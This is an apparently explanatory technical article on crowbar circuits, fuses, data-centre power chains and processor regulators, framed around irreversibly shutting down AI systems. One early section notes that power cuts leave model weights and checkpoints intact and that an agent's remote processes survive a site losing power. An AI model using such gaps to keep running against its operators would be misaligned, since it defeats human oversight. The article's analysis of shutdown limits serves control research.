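# Hardware Kill Switches: Crowbar Circuits, Sacrificial Fuses and Irreversible Shutdown of Computing and AI Systems

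## Supply voltage, short circuits and what an AI system runs on

A hardware kill switch stops a machine by physical means, without relying on its software. Engineers have long used a similar device, the crowbar circuit, to protect electronic equipment from excessive supply voltage. When the voltage rises too high, it short-circuits the supply, and the resulting surge of current often melts a fuse, so the equipment stays off until someone replaces the fuse. This kind of shutdown is appealing for AI systems because their operators may one day need to stop one and be sure that it stays stopped. Whether it would work depends on some basic electricity and on what an AI system physically consists of.

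### Voltage, current, resistance and power

Voltage, measured in volts (V), is the energy a source gives to each unit of charge, or loosely, the push behind the current. A car battery supplies about 12 V. Current, measured in amperes (A), is the rate at which charge flows. A car headlight in a worked example from the textbook section *Electric Power and Energy* draws 2.5 A. Resistance, measured in ohms (Ω), is voltage divided by current, which for the lit headlight is 12 ÷ 2.5 = 4.8 Ω. Power, measured in watts (W), is the rate of energy use and equals voltage times current, which here is 12 × 2.5 = 30 W.

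With V for voltage, I for current, R for resistance and P for power, the relations are V = IR and P = IV. Combining them gives two more formulas, which hold for anything that behaves as a plain resistor:

P = I²R and P = V²/R

A good deal of electrical damage happens because heating rises with the square of the current or voltage. Doubling the current through a wire quadruples the heat, and so does doubling the voltage across a fixed resistance.

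An overcurrent is a current larger than a wire or component can carry without overheating. Whether it causes damage depends on how long it lasts as well as how large it is. The cold filament of the same headlight has a resistance of only 0.35 Ω, so it draws about 34 A when switched on, nearly fourteen times its steady current. This surge does not damage the filament, because the current falls quickly as the filament warms. Manufacturers design most fuses and circuit breakers to tolerate brief surges like this.

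*Electric Current, Resistance, and Ohm's Law* defines a short circuit as an unintended low-resistance path between the terminals of a voltage source. A 0.001 Ω metal bar across the terminals of a 12 V battery with an internal resistance of 0.01 Ω draws 12 ÷ 0.011, or about 1,090 A. Nearly all of the 12 V drops across the battery's internal resistance, leaving only about 1.1 V between the terminals, so anything else on the same supply loses power. A crowbar circuit creates such a path deliberately to bring the voltage down, while a fuse responds to the surge in current.

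Heat can make a short circuit worse by ionising the material in its path. The freed charges lower the resistance, which raises the power and causes more ionisation. *Electric Current, Resistance, and Ohm's Law* gives 480 V, a common industrial supply voltage, as an example of a voltage that makes this hazard more likely. Many data centres power their computers from a 480 V supply.

An overvoltage is a supply voltage higher than the connected circuit can withstand. *Electric Power and Energy* gives the simple example of a 25 W bulb made for 120 V. The bulb draws nearly 100 W at 240 V, glows very brightly for a moment and burns out.

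### How little excess a chip can take

A processor tolerates a much smaller change in voltage than the doubling the bulb needed. A rail is a conductor that supplies a circuit at one fixed voltage, and the core rail feeds the part of a chip that computes. *Emerging Vertical Power Delivery in AI Data Centers* (Zahner, Habibi and Ferdowsi, 2026) reports that core rail voltage has fallen from around 1 V to between 0.6 and 0.8 V in the graphics processing units (GPUs) and other accelerators that do most AI computation. The paper's rule of thumb allows a swing of 5–10% around the nominal value.

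Manufacturers publish exact voltage limits for some chips. AMD's *Versal AI Edge Series Data Sheet* (2026) covers programmable chips rather than data-centre GPUs, but their cores run at similar voltages. The main settings are 0.70, 0.80 and 0.88 V, each with a tolerance of about ±3%, and the absolute maximum is 0.970 V, only 0.09 V above the highest setting. AMD's *Versal Premium Series Data Sheet* (2026) gives the same limit for a related series and warns that stress beyond it might cause permanent damage. Intel's *Agilex™ 7 FPGAs and SoCs Device Data Sheet* (2024) gives a core limit of 1.21 V, based on experiments with the devices and theoretical models of how they break down.

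Part of the reason is size. A transistor's control terminal sits on an insulating layer a few nanometres thick, so even one volt across it creates an intense electric field. A somewhat higher voltage wears the insulation out faster, and a much higher one breaks through it.

A manufacturer does not guarantee a chip beyond its maximum rating, but exceeding that rating does not necessarily destroy the chip. Hannaford's *Intel Core 13th and 14th Gen Desktop Instability Root Cause Update* traces instability in two generations of Intel desktop processors to a clock circuit that wears gradually under elevated voltage and temperature. Intel's *Link to Summary Article for Gen 13/14 K-SKU Desktop Processors* attributes the extra voltage to an algorithm in the microcode, the low-level code inside the processor, which led to requests for the wrong voltage. Faulty code can therefore cause an overvoltage,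 as can a broken part.

Some converter failures can cause a gross overvoltage by connecting the core rail to the adjacent 12 V supply, which is about fifteen times the chip's nominal voltage. No chip of this kind could be expected to survive that for long.

### From the grid to the core rail

A data centre takes power from the grid at tens of thousands of volts and delivers it to the chip at less than one volt. Because P = IV, delivering the same power at a lower voltage requires a larger current, and the heat lost in the conductors grows with the square of that current. Designers therefore lower the voltage in steps and keep it high for as much of the distance as they can.

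NVIDIA's *Building the 800 VDC Ecosystem for Efficient, Scalable AI Factories* describes a chain in which the utility supplies power at around 35,000 V as alternating current (AC), which reverses direction many times a second. A transformer lowers this to 415 V, or 480 V at many American sites. The power then passes through an uninterruptible power supply (UPS), whose batteries carry the load when the grid fails until backup generators take over. Power supplies in the racks, the cabinets that hold the computers, then convert it to about 50 V direct current (DC), which flows one way only. Zahner and colleagues describe the remaining steps, in which converters on the circuit board reduce the voltage to 12 V and then, close to the processor, to that of the core rail.

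The currents in the table below are calculated for a load of 120 kilowatts, roughly what one of NVIDIA's 72-GPU racks draws today. The calculation ignores losses and assumes each stage carries the whole load.

| Stage | Typical voltage | Current needed for 120 kW |
|---|---|---|
| Utility feed | 35,000 V AC | about 2 A per conductor |
| Distribution to the racks, with UPS and generators | 415–480 V AC | about 145–167 A per conductor |
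| Output of the rack power supplies | 48–54 V DC | about 2,200–2,500 A |
| Intermediate rail on the board | 12 V DC | 10,000 A |
| Core rails | 0.6–0.8 V DC | 150,000–200,000 A, summed over all chips |

One processor's share of the bottom row is still large. Zahner and colleagues cite projections of 2,000 A or more per processor by 2028, and the draw can change at a rate of 2,000 A per microsecond when a GPU goes from idle to full load. The converter cannot respond that fast, so capacitors on the board and in the chip's package supply the charge in the meantime. According to NVIDIA, an idle rack draws around 30% of its full load and takes milliseconds to go from one level to the other. A protective device that is set too sensitively would trigger during these normal changes.

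Racks are now outgrowing the 50 V stage. Song, Kong and colleagues calculate in *From Grid to Chip* (2026) that a one-megawatt rack would need about 20,000 A at 48 V. The industry is responding by bringing 800 V DC to the rack, which cuts the current to about a fifteenth of what 54 V requires. In early versions, a shelf of converters inside the rack turns 800 V back into 54 V so that existing computers can use it. In NVIDIA's planned Kyber rack, the 800 V supply runs to a converter next to the GPU, which converts it directly to 12 V.

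Distribution at 800 V DC is still the exception. *800 VDC Architecture*, a 2026 NVIDIA white paper by Huntington and Tu, treats AC distribution as the default and 800 V as an additional option. It gives the third quarter of 2026 as the start of production for racks that make 800 V from an ordinary AC supply, and the third quarter of 2027 at the earliest for equipment that serves a whole row. It also notes that with direct current, an electric arc across an opening contact can sustain itself, which complicates any attempt to cut the power. Alternating current helps an arc die out because it passes through zero in every cycle.

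Someone could stop the hardware at any of these stages. Opening a breaker at the utility feed cuts power to a whole site in one action, unless the batteries and generators take over. A device on a core rail stops a single chip and has to handle a thousand amperes or more.

### Weights, copies and agents

The AI system itself is harder to locate. A trained model is a large set of numbers, called weights, that determine how it turns an input into an output. A model with 100 billion weights at two bytes each takes up 200 gigabytes and would fit on a laptop's drive. The weights are stored as a file, which anyone with access can copy.

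To run the model, software copies the weights from storage into the memory of an accelerator, or of several if the model is too big for one. A company with many users runs many copies at once. Accelerator memory needs constant power, so a loaded copy disappears soon after the power goes off, but the file in storage remains.

Training also leaves copies of the unfinished weights, because engineers save them at intervals as checkpoints so that a crash loses only the work since the last save. Song and colleagues class pre-training, the first and largest phase of training, as interruptible for this reason. They report that such work is worth less than a tenth as much per unit of electricity as on-demand work under a service agreement, so it is a natural candidate for pausing when the grid is short of power. They also discuss moving computing work between data centres, even across continents,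 to relieve a strained grid, though delays and privacy constraints tie some tasks to one region. With these practices, a power cut need not end the work, which can resume from a checkpoint or continue at another site.

An agent is a model connected to a program that carries out actions. The program gives the model a task and a list of tools, such as a web browser or a command line. The model outputs the name of a tool and an instruction for it, and the program executes the instruction and returns the result as new input. This loop repeats until the task is finished. An agent can use such tools to start processes on other machines over a network. Those processes do not depend on the accelerator that produced the instruction, so a script on a rented server keeps running after the model's data centre loses power.

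"Switching off an AI" can mean three different things. Stopping a computation means ending a program, as when an operator cancels a training run or closes a running copy of a model. The machine stays on, and a single command can start the work again. Stopping a machine means cutting its power or disabling its hardware. This ends every computation on that machine, but the weights survive in storage, and any other machine with enough memory can load them. Deleting a model means erasing its weights everywhere, including backups, checkpoints and copies on other people's computers, which nobody can do without knowing where all the copies are.

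Achieving one of these does not achieve the others. Burning out an accelerator leaves the model intact, and erasing the stored file may not halt a copy already in memory. Crowbars and fuses act only on machines. The remaining questions are how a circuit can shut itself off permanently and whether that helps when people need to stop an AI system.

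## How a crowbar circuit works

A crowbar circuit sits between a supply rail and ground and passes almost no current until an overvoltage triggers it. Dynex (2026), a British manufacturer of high-power thyristors, traces the name to the idea of laying a crowbar across bare supply conductors.

The overvoltage often comes from the power supply itself. A simple regulator for a 5 V rail takes in 10 to 15 V and drops the excess across a transistor in series with the load. If that transistor fails as a short circuit, the whole input voltage reaches the rail. Even 10 V would destroy many chips, according to Electronics Notes' *SCR Thyristor Crowbar*. Human error can also cause an overvoltage. An application note on protection circuits from the chip manufacturer onsemi gives the example of someone dropping a tool across two rails of different voltages during a repair.

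### From overvoltage to shutdown

The shutdown runs in this order:

1. The rail voltage rises past a threshold, which a sensor detects.
2. The sensor sends a pulse of current into a thyristor, a semiconductor switch between the rail and ground.
3. The thyristor turns on and latches, so it stays on after the pulse ends.
4. The capacitors on the rail discharge through the thyristor in a surge, and the rail drops to a volt or two.
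5. The power supply keeps feeding the short circuit until it limits its own current or a fuse opens.

A thyristor conducts current from its anode to its cathode only after a pulse enters at its third terminal, the gate. The main current then keeps the device on until that current falls below a small value called the holding current, which Axotron's *Crowbar circuits* (2008) puts at a few tens of milliamperes in many devices. An ordinary transistor would be harder to use here because it needs continuous drive at its control terminal, and shorting the rail removes the power for that drive.

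On an AC line, a thyristor can turn off when the current crosses zero, but direct current has no zero crossings, so the short circuit lasts until something interrupts it. Dynex lists three ways to do this: a fuse, an extra circuit that forces the current to zero, or a special thyristor that a gate signal can turn off. If the supply survives the fault, an operator can reset the crowbar by switching the supply off, or by pressing a reset switch if the designer included one.

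The last step depends on whether the supply limits its current. A current-limited supply can feed the short circuit indefinitely, so the thyristor needs a heat sink. At 10 A, with 1.5 V across it, the thyristor gives off 15 W. onsemi suggests using the sensor's output to switch off the supply as well, which removes most of this heat. A supply without a current limit needs a fuse or a circuit breaker. onsemi says the fuse is meant to prevent a fire and that designers should not count on it to save the thyristor.

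### Crowbar and clamp

A clamp also protects against overvoltage, but it limits the voltage instead of collapsing it, absorbing the excess energy as heat. When the overvoltage ends, the clamp stops conducting and the equipment keeps running.

A clamp absorbs more power than a crowbar carrying the same current because it holds the voltage higher. If a fault drives 50 A into a protective device on a 5 V rail, a clamp that holds the rail at 6.2 V absorbs 310 W, while a crowbar thyristor with 1.5 V across it absorbs 75 W. The textbook chapter *Device Protection* compares the voltage that reaches the load in each case and finds that the load is also under less stress with a device that switches to a low voltage than with one that clamps.

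Dynex compares two common crowbar devices with two common clamps. A gas discharge tube holds sealed gas that becomes conductive at a set voltage. A metal-oxide varistor is a resistor whose resistance falls steeply above a certain voltage. A transient voltage suppression diode does a similar job with a semiconductor junction.

| Device | Type | Response time | Current it can handle | Best suited to |
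|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thyristor | Crowbar | Microseconds | Tens of thousands of amperes | High-energy or sustained overvoltage |
| Gas discharge tube | Crowbar | Milliseconds | Hundreds of thousands of amperes | Extremely large surges |
| Metal-oxide varistor | Clamp | Microseconds | Thousands of amperes | Lower-energy events that the equipment should ride through |
| Suppression diode | Clamp | Nanoseconds | Hundreds of amperes | Fast, low-energy spikes |

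Designers often combine the two types. A varistor responds well to a lightning surge but overheats if it conducts for long. A thyristor behind it can collapse the voltage, so the varistor stops conducting. The manufacturer sells thyristors, but its account of the clamps' weakness follows from the arithmetic above.

For a shutdown device, the important difference is that equipment behind a clamp keeps running through the fault, while equipment behind a thyristor crowbar stops and stays off until someone resets or repairs it.

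### The Zener and thyristor version

The simplest crowbar uses a Zener diode as its sensor. A Zener diode connected in reverse blocks current up to a set voltage and conducts above it. Electronics Notes describes a four-component version for a 5 V rail: a thyristor, a 6.2 V Zener diode from the rail to the thyristor's gate, a resistor of about 100 Ω from the gate to ground, and a capacitor of about 0.1 µF at the gate. In normal operation, the resistor holds the gate at ground potential. When the rail voltage rises far enough, current flows through the Zener diode into the gate and turns on the thyristor.

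According to Axotron, the rail has to reach the Zener voltage plus the voltage that the gate needs, typically around 1 V, so the 6.2 V diode fires the crowbar at roughly 7 V. After allowing for component tolerances, a designer can guarantee firing only at 20–40% above the nominal rail voltage, according to Electronics Notes, with the larger margins on low-voltage rails. A 5 V rail may therefore reach up to 7 V before the crowbar fires, which is about the voltage at which damage to the protected chips may begin.

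onsemi finds three faults in this design:

- **The threshold is fixed.** A designer can change it only by choosing a different diode, and manufacturers sell Zener diodes in set values. Axotron adds that their tolerance is 2–5%, that they drift with temperature, and that the thyristor's own trigger voltage varies even more.
- **The circuit cannot ignore brief transients.** A harmless spike of a few microseconds can fire the thyristor and shut the equipment down. The capacitor at the gate absorbs some spikes, but Electronics Notes says that its value may need some experiment, and that a nearby radio transmitter may still cause false triggering.
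- **A slow rise fires the thyristor weakly.** If the rail creeps upward, so does the current through the Zener diode. The thyristor then receives a slowly growing trickle instead of a sharp pulse, and it may turn on too gradually to survive the surge that follows.

Replacing the Zener diode with an adjustable voltage reference, a small, inexpensive chip, solves much of the first problem. Axotron gives such a circuit, with a reference that a designer can set to within 1–3%. The circuit still uses a capacitor to filter out spikes, so its delay remains approximate.

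### A sensing chip with an adjustable threshold and delay

onsemi's *MC3423 Overvoltage Crowbar Sensing Circuit* (2005) describes a chip that deals with all three faults. The design is old, but its two formulas show the choices that any crowbar designer has to make.

The chip contains a stable reference of 2.6 V. Two resistors, R1 and R2, form a divider that presents it with a fixed fraction of the rail voltage. R1 runs from the rail to the sensing pin, and R2 from the pin to ground, so the pin sees the rail voltage multiplied by R2/(R1 + R2). The chip responds when this fraction reaches 2.6 V. Rearranging gives the rail voltage at which it trips:

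V_trip = 2.6 V × (1 + R1/R2)

To trip at 6.2 V with R2 = 2.7 kΩ, a designer solves for R1:

R1 = 2.7 kΩ × (6.2/2.6 − 1) ≈ 3.74 kΩ

The accuracy of the trip voltage is limited by the reference. The data sheet specifies a sensing threshold of 2.45 to 2.75 V at room temperature, so even with perfect resistors the circuit could trip anywhere from about 5.84 to 6.56 V. This is still more accurate than a Zener diode, and the designer can adjust a resistor to compensate for an individual chip's threshold.

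The chip drives the thyristor's gate with a pulse of up to 300 mA that rises at about 400 mA per microsecond. The pulse is equally steep whether the rail voltage crosses the threshold quickly or slowly, so a slow rise in rail voltage no longer causes weak triggering.

An optional capacitor C sets a delay. When the rail passes the trip voltage, the chip begins to charge the capacitor with a constant current. If the capacitor reaches 2.6 V, the chip fires the thyristor. If the rail returns to normal first, the chip discharges the capacitor about ten times as fast as it charged, and the timing starts again at the next overvoltage. With the delay in seconds and C in farads, the formula is:

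delay = 12,000 × C

A capacitor of 0.01 µF gives a delay of about 0.12 ms. The delay equals the capacitance times the reference voltage, divided by the charging current, which is nominally 0.2 mA. onsemi guarantees only that this current is between 0.1 and 0.3 mA, so the actual delay could be anywhere from about 0.09 to 0.26 ms.

A longer delay prevents false trips from longer bursts of electrical noise, but it also exposes the load to a real overvoltage for longer. How much this matters depends on how fast the rail voltage rises. Suppose a fault pushes 50 A more into the rail than the load draws, and the rail has 10,000 µF of capacitance. The voltage then rises at 50 ÷ 0.01 = 5,000 V per second, or 5 V per millisecond. With a delay of 0.12 ms, a rail that passed the threshold at 6.2 V reaches 6.8 V before the thyristor fires. With a delay of 1 ms, it would reach 11.2 V if the faulty supply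 could drive it that high. Without a delay capacitor, the chip responds in 0.5 to 1 µs and the rail voltage hardly changes in that time, but a microsecond spike can then shut down the equipment, which is a bigger problem across thousands of machines than on one.

The data sheet describes a compromise: a second path, through a Zener diode, that bypasses the delay. The chip then fires at once if the rail exceeds the diode's voltage by 1.4 V. With a 6.8 V diode, the circuit would not fire during a brief rise to 7 V but would fire immediately at 8.2 V. Another input on the chip fires the crowbar on command, whatever the rail voltage, so the circuit can be used for purposes other than overvoltage protection.

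Newer chips apply the same principles with tighter limits. Analog Devices' *LTC1696 Overvoltage Protection Controller* has a threshold accurate to ±2% and can monitor rails from 24 V down to 0.8 V. It has an adjustable delay and latches after a fault until it receives a reset signal. Its output can either fire a thyristor to short-circuit the supply or turn off transistors to disconnect the input.

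### The surge through the thyristor

The thyristor is in the most danger immediately after it fires. The large capacitors that smooth the rail's voltage, both in the supply and next to the load, all discharge at once through the new short circuit, while the supply may take time to respond.

Take a rail with 10,000 µF of capacitance, charged to 6.2 V, and a total resistance of 20 mΩ in the capacitors, wiring and thyristor. By Ohm's law the initial current is:

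I₀ = V/R = 6.2 ÷ 0.020 = 310 A

The current then decays exponentially with a time constant of RC = 0.020 × 0.010 = 0.0002 s, or 200 µs, so it is almost zero within a millisecond.

Engineers measure the heating effect of such a pulse by its I²t, the square of the current multiplied by time. For a current that changes, they add up I² over the whole pulse. An exponential discharge gives a simple result:

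I²t = CV²/2R = (0.010 × 6.2²) ÷ (2 × 0.020) ≈ 9.6 A²s

The capacitors held only 0.19 joules, which is the I²t multiplied by the resistance. These figures are somewhat high because they leave out the thyristor's voltage drop. With a 1.5 V drop, the initial current is about 235 A.

onsemi identifies three properties of the surge that can destroy a thyristor: how fast the current rises, how high it peaks, and how much heat it delivers in total.

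A thyristor can be damaged if its current rises too quickly. Conduction begins in a small region near the gate and spreads across the silicon. If the current rises faster than this region grows, it concentrates in a small area and overheats it. This can destroy the thyristor immediately or gradually weaken its ability to block voltage when it is off. onsemi gives 200 A per microsecond as a typical maximum rate of rise for thyristors rated below 50 A, assuming a gate pulse that reaches five times the minimum trigger current in less than a microsecond. The weak pulse from a simple Zener circuit does not meet this condition.

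A small coil in series slows the rise. The voltage across an inductance equals the inductance times the rate of change of current, so with 6.2 V on the rail and 1 V left across the thyristor, the minimum inductance is:

L = (6.2 − 1) V ÷ 200 A/µs = 26 nH

The coil also slows the fall of the rail voltage, so the load remains exposed for longer.

**Peak current.** Too high a peak overheats the thyristor even if the current rises slowly enough. The limit is proportional to the area of the silicon, so designers choose a larger thyristor or add resistance, which again slows the discharge. onsemi's selection guide includes a 25 A series with a surge rating of 160 A, about half the 310 A in the example. The two figures are not directly comparable, because a thyristor can withstand a higher peak in a shorter pulse. Dynex rates one of its large thyristors at 35 kA for a 10 ms pulse and about 62 kA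 for a 3 ms pulse. Designers therefore need the curve of peak current against pulse length, and even then onsemi recommends making the final choice by experiment.

**Total heat.** The supply poses a greater risk of overheating the thyristor than the capacitors do. A thyristor that can withstand a 160 A half-sine pulse lasting 10 ms has an I²t limit of 128 A²s, thirteen times what the capacitors deliver in the example. But if a supply without a current limit then drives 100 A through the thyristor, it adds 10,000 A²s every second and reaches 128 A²s in 13 ms. The fuse or breaker must cut the current within that time to protect the thyristor.

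A thyristor that fails during the surge usually becomes a short circuit, which continues to protect the load. onsemi cautions that this is hard to guarantee, because a large enough surge will burn the device open. The load is then unprotected while the fault continues.

The same calculations apply at much higher voltages, including the 800 V supplies now coming into data centres. Dynex works through a crowbar for a 15,000 µF capacitor bank charged to 1,400 V, which stores 14.7 kilojoules. The wiring has an inductance of 10 µH, which limits the initial rise in current to 1,400 ÷ 10 = 140 A per microsecond. In a simulation the current peaks at 50 kA. The chosen thyristor can withstand about 61 kA for 3 ms and a rise of 300 A per microsecond, and the simulated silicon temperature reaches 103 °C, against a maximum of 125 °C. Smaller thyristors in the comparison tolerate a faster rise but cannot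 withstand the peak current. The ratings are for limited use, and the manufacturer guarantees survival of at least 100 such surges, which is enough for a crowbar that fires only in an emergency.

### Why a thyristor fails on a core rail

Thyristors suit a rail of 5 V, 12 V or 800 V, but not a processor's core rail. Current in a thyristor crosses junctions between layers of silicon, which causes a voltage drop of a volt or more even when the device is fully on. Axotron gives a range of 1 to 2 V. Chan and Sekanina (2013), in *µModule Regulator Powers and Protects Low Voltage µProcessors, ASICs and FPGAs*, note that at high currents this drop is comparable to the core voltage or above it. A thyristor therefore cannot pull a 0.8 V rail down to a safe level, and at best clamps it poorly at about twice the normal voltage.

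A MOSFET, a transistor switch that conducts only while its control terminal is driven, avoids this problem because it behaves like a small resistor when fully on. A 3 mΩ MOSFET drops only 0.03 V at 10 A.

Analog Devices' *Bench Comparison of Two Overvoltage Protection (Crowbar) Methods* tests the two types on a 1.0 V rail. The regulator had a 38 V input and could supply up to 10 A. Its protection circuit sent a firing signal within half a microsecond of detecting an output more than 10% above normal. It also disconnected the input through a separate MOSFET. To simulate a failed regulator, the testers shorted the input to the internal point that feeds the output. They repeated the test with three different crowbar devices.

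With a 3 mΩ MOSFET, the rail never exceeded 1.16 V. With the first thyristor, it rose to 1.6 V, matching the thyristor's rated on-state voltage, and stayed there even after the input had fallen nearly to zero. The second thyristor had a lower on-state rating of 1.15 V, but the rail still peaked at 1.7 V before coming down. In both thyristor tests, the peak came 12 to 14 µs after the overvoltage began, which Analog Devices attributes to the thyristors' slow response.

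The test has limits. Analog Devices sells the regulator, the article reports results for only one MOSFET and two thyristors, and a 38 V input creates a harsher fault than the 12 V that usually feeds a processor's regulator. Another thyristor or a stronger gate pulse might shorten the delay. The thyristor's on-state voltage is harder to avoid because it comes from the structure of the device.

Even the MOSFET's result leaves little margin. The AMD chips described earlier have an absolute maximum of 0.970 V. A peak 16% above nominal would take a 0.80 V core to 0.93 V, within the limit, but a 0.88 V core to 1.02 V, above it. Chan and Sekanina show that setting the same regulator's threshold at 5% above nominal instead of 10% lowers the peak to 1.1 V. At that ratio the 0.88 V core would just stay within its limit, but the lower threshold leaves less room for normal fluctuations.

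High current is another difficulty, because a 3 mΩ MOSFET that drops 0.3 V at 100 A would drop 3 V at 1,000 A. Keeping the drop to 0.1 V at 1,000 A would take about thirty such MOSFETs in parallel. The regulator of a large processor already contains many MOSFETs for other reasons.

### Crowbars inside processor regulators

The converter next to a processor produces the core voltage by rapid switching. A high-side MOSFET connects a coil to the 12 V supply for a small part of each cycle, and a low-side MOSFET connects the coil to ground for the rest. The coil and the output capacitors smooth the pulses into a steady voltage. The high-side MOSFET conducts about 7% of the time to produce 0.8 V. Regulators for large processors run several of these pairs in parallel.

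If the controller turns every high-side MOSFET off and every low-side MOSFET on, the output drains to ground through the coils, so the regulator's existing parts act as a crowbar. Texas Instruments (2016) describes this response in the TPS53632G controller. When the output voltage rises too far above its target, the controller turns on the low-side MOSFETs and holds them on until someone cycles the controller's own power.

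A thyristor latches by itself, whereas here the controller stores the fault and keeps driving the MOSFETs. The controller runs on a separate supply of a few volts, so the crowbar stays on when the core rail collapses but turns off if that supply is removed.

The TPS53632G has two overvoltage thresholds. One follows the target voltage, which changes as the processor works, but this threshold is inactive much of the time. The other is fixed and always active. In the lower-voltage mode of a related controller, the TPS53647, the moving threshold is about 0.225 V above the target and the fixed one is 1.75 V (Texas Instruments, 2015). On a 0.8 V rail, that controller would respond at about 1.03 V, or at 1.75 V if only the fixed threshold applied. Both are above the 0.970 V that AMD allows for its chips. This protection is meant for gross faults, and a smaller overvoltage could wear out or damage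 a chip without triggering it.

Other controllers let the designer choose the response. The Texas Instruments TPS53676 offers a fixed threshold anywhere from 0.6 to 3.7 V and several programmed responses to a fault, one of which is to ignore it. On the TPS544C26, a regulator in another series, crossing the fixed threshold always latches the high-side MOSFET off and the low-side MOSFET on, whatever the programmed response, but a signal on the enable pin clears the latch (Texas Instruments, 2022). A protective crowbar may therefore depend on settings that someone can change, and the shutdown may last only until a signal resets it.

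Some regulators also avoid the violent discharge of a thyristor crowbar. The TPS548C26 lets reverse current through its low-side MOSFET reach 16 A, then briefly switches to the high-side MOSFET, and repeats this until the output capacitors are empty. It then latches the low-side MOSFET on (Texas Instruments, 2023). The TPS536C9T, a newer controller for servers and AI accelerators, has what Texas Instruments calls a soft-shutdown option for overvoltage faults.

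The low-side crowbar is weak against a high-side MOSFET that fails as a short circuit, because turning on the low-side MOSFET then connects 12 V directly to ground through both transistors. In a converter with a single pair, the point between them settles at a voltage that depends on their resistances. If the resistances are equal, that is half the input voltage, which is far too high for a processor. Analog Devices' *10A μModule Step-Down Regulator with Advanced Input and Load Protection* (2014) concludes that the common low-side method works for overvoltages caused by a sudden drop in load but not very well for this fault. But Texas Instruments presents the fixed threshold of the TPS544C26 as protection against this same fault.

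Both companies have products to sell, and the outcome depends largely on how soon something upstream cuts the 12 V supply. In the Analog Devices design, one extra MOSFET shorts the output, with a response time of 0.5 µs, and another disconnects the input within 2.6 µs. The circuit detects the fault with a separate voltage reference, so a failure of the regulator's main reference cannot disable the protection.

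Texas Instruments leaves the disconnection to the designer of the surrounding system. Its TPS53647 has a fault pin that signals serious failures, including a shorted high-side MOSFET. The company recommends using the signal either to turn off the AC power supply or to fire a thyristor that short-circuits the regulator's input and blows a fuse. The older thyristor crowbar works here because the input is at 12 V, where the thyristor's drop of a volt or two is harmless.

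## Fuses and the degrees of irreversibility

A crowbar shorts the supply but does not interrupt the current. If the supply has no current limit of its own, a fuse usually interrupts the current. A fuse, the simplest irreversible part in electronics, is a metal link wired in series with the load that melts when too much current flows through it. Once it has melted, no signal can close the circuit again.

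### How a fuse clears a short circuit

According to *Device Protection*, the link in a fast fuse is a silver strip 0.04 to 0.25 mm thick with rows of holes punched across it. The narrow necks of silver between the holes have the highest resistance, so they heat up most. Quartz sand surrounds the strip inside a ceramic body. At normal current, heat escapes through the sand and the end connections as fast as the strip produces it, and the temperature settles safely below the melting point.

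Eaton, a manufacturer of industrial fuses, describes what happens in a short circuit:

1. The current rises so quickly that the heat has no time to leave the necks, and they melt.
2. An arc forms across each gap, and current continues to flow through it.
3. The arcs burn back the ends of the strip, which makes them longer and raises their resistance. The metal vapour combines with the sand to form a rock-like insulator called fulgurite.
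4. The current falls to zero and the arcs go out, typically within a few milliseconds of the start of the fault.

Melting alone does not stop the current because the wiring has inductance, which opposes any change in current. If L is the inductance and the circuit's resistance is small enough to ignore, the current changes at this rate:

dI/dt = (V_supply − V_arc) ÷ L

The current falls only while the voltage across the arcs exceeds the supply voltage. Each row of necks adds another arc in series, so the number of rows determines the fuse's voltage rating. The width of the necks determines how much heat it takes to melt them.

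### Melting time and I²t

The melting I²t of a fuse is the current squared multiplied by the time the link takes to melt. The arcing I²t covers the period from melting until the current stops. Littelfuse's *Fuseology Design Guide* adds the two to get the clearing I²t, which is what the rest of the circuit has to withstand:

clearing I²t = melting I²t + arcing I²t

Suppose a fuse has a melting I²t of 100 A²s and a short circuit drives a steady 1,000 A through it. The melting time is:

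t = 100 ÷ 1,000² = 0.0001 s = 0.1 ms

At 500 A, the same fuse would take four times as long, or 0.4 ms.

This calculation treats the melting I²t as a constant, which is accurate only if almost all the heat stays in the link. Littelfuse measures the value by raising a current pulse until the link melts within about 8 ms, or within 1 ms for thin-film fuses. A 100 A²s fuse melts in 8 ms at √(100 ÷ 0.008), or about 112 A, so the formula works above that current. At lower currents, heat escapes from the link, so the fuse takes longer to melt than the formula predicts. At 10 A the formula gives one second, but such a fuse could normally carry 10 A indefinitely.

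Eaton's figures for a 200 A fuse show how large the error becomes. The fuse melts in 5 seconds at 750 A, an I²t of 2.8 million A²s. At 440 A it takes two minutes, and the I²t is 23 million A²s, eight times as much.

For slower faults, designers therefore use a time-current curve, which plots melting time against current. The curve falls steeply because a larger current melts the link much sooner. Littelfuse cautions that these curves show averages and that production batches vary, and Eaton allows a tolerance of 10% on the current.

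### Breaking capacity and direct current

Breaking capacity is the largest current a fuse can safely interrupt at its rated voltage. Littelfuse gives values from 35 A for some small 250 V fuses to 200,000 A for an industrial 600 V series. If the current exceeds the breaking capacity, the fuse may burst or fail to interrupt it. A crowbar deliberately short-circuits the supply, so the fuse must be able to interrupt the largest current the supply can deliver into that short circuit.

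Direct current is harder to interrupt because it has no zero crossings to help extinguish the arc. Eaton puts the DC voltage rating of most fuses at 75% or less of their AC rating, and the rating drops further when the circuit's inductance is high relative to its resistance. *Device Protection* warns that there is no safe rule for converting an AC rating into a DC one.

A fast fuse on a DC supply may also need a minimum fault current. Eaton gives the example of a 500 V DC circuit with a resistance of 16 mΩ and an inductance of 0.64 mH, in which a short circuit draws about 31,000 A. The chosen fuse is rated for 1,100 A and 1,250 V AC. By Eaton's method, it needs a fault current of at least 20,100 A to clear reliably in this circuit. A fault of 5,000 A, more than four times the fuse's current rating, could melt the link too slowly and leave an arc that the fuse cannot extinguish.

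Most data centres use batteries for backup power. A fully charged battery may deliver enough current to open a fast fuse, but Eaton notes that the same battery may fall well short as it discharges. The 800 V DC supplies now entering data centres need fuses designed and tested for direct current.

### Matching a fuse to a crowbar

A crowbar's fuse must be large enough to carry the load's normal current for years, yet small enough to open before the short circuit destroys the thyristor.

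Littelfuse recommends loading a fuse to no more than 75% of its rating at 25 °C so that it doesn't blow in normal use. A rail that draws 15 A therefore needs a 20 A fuse. Surges can require a larger one, because repeated heating and cooling fatigue the link. By Littelfuse's figures, a fuse can survive 100,000 pulses if the I²t of each is 22% of the fuse's melting I²t, but only about 100 at 48%.

Slower swings in load have a similar effect. In one of Eaton's examples, the current alternates between 150 A for two minutes and 100 A for fifteen minutes. A 200 A fuse is too small for this, so Eaton recommends 250 A. AI computers also swing between low and full load, so their fuses need a similar allowance. However, the thyristor heats up more before a larger fuse clears.

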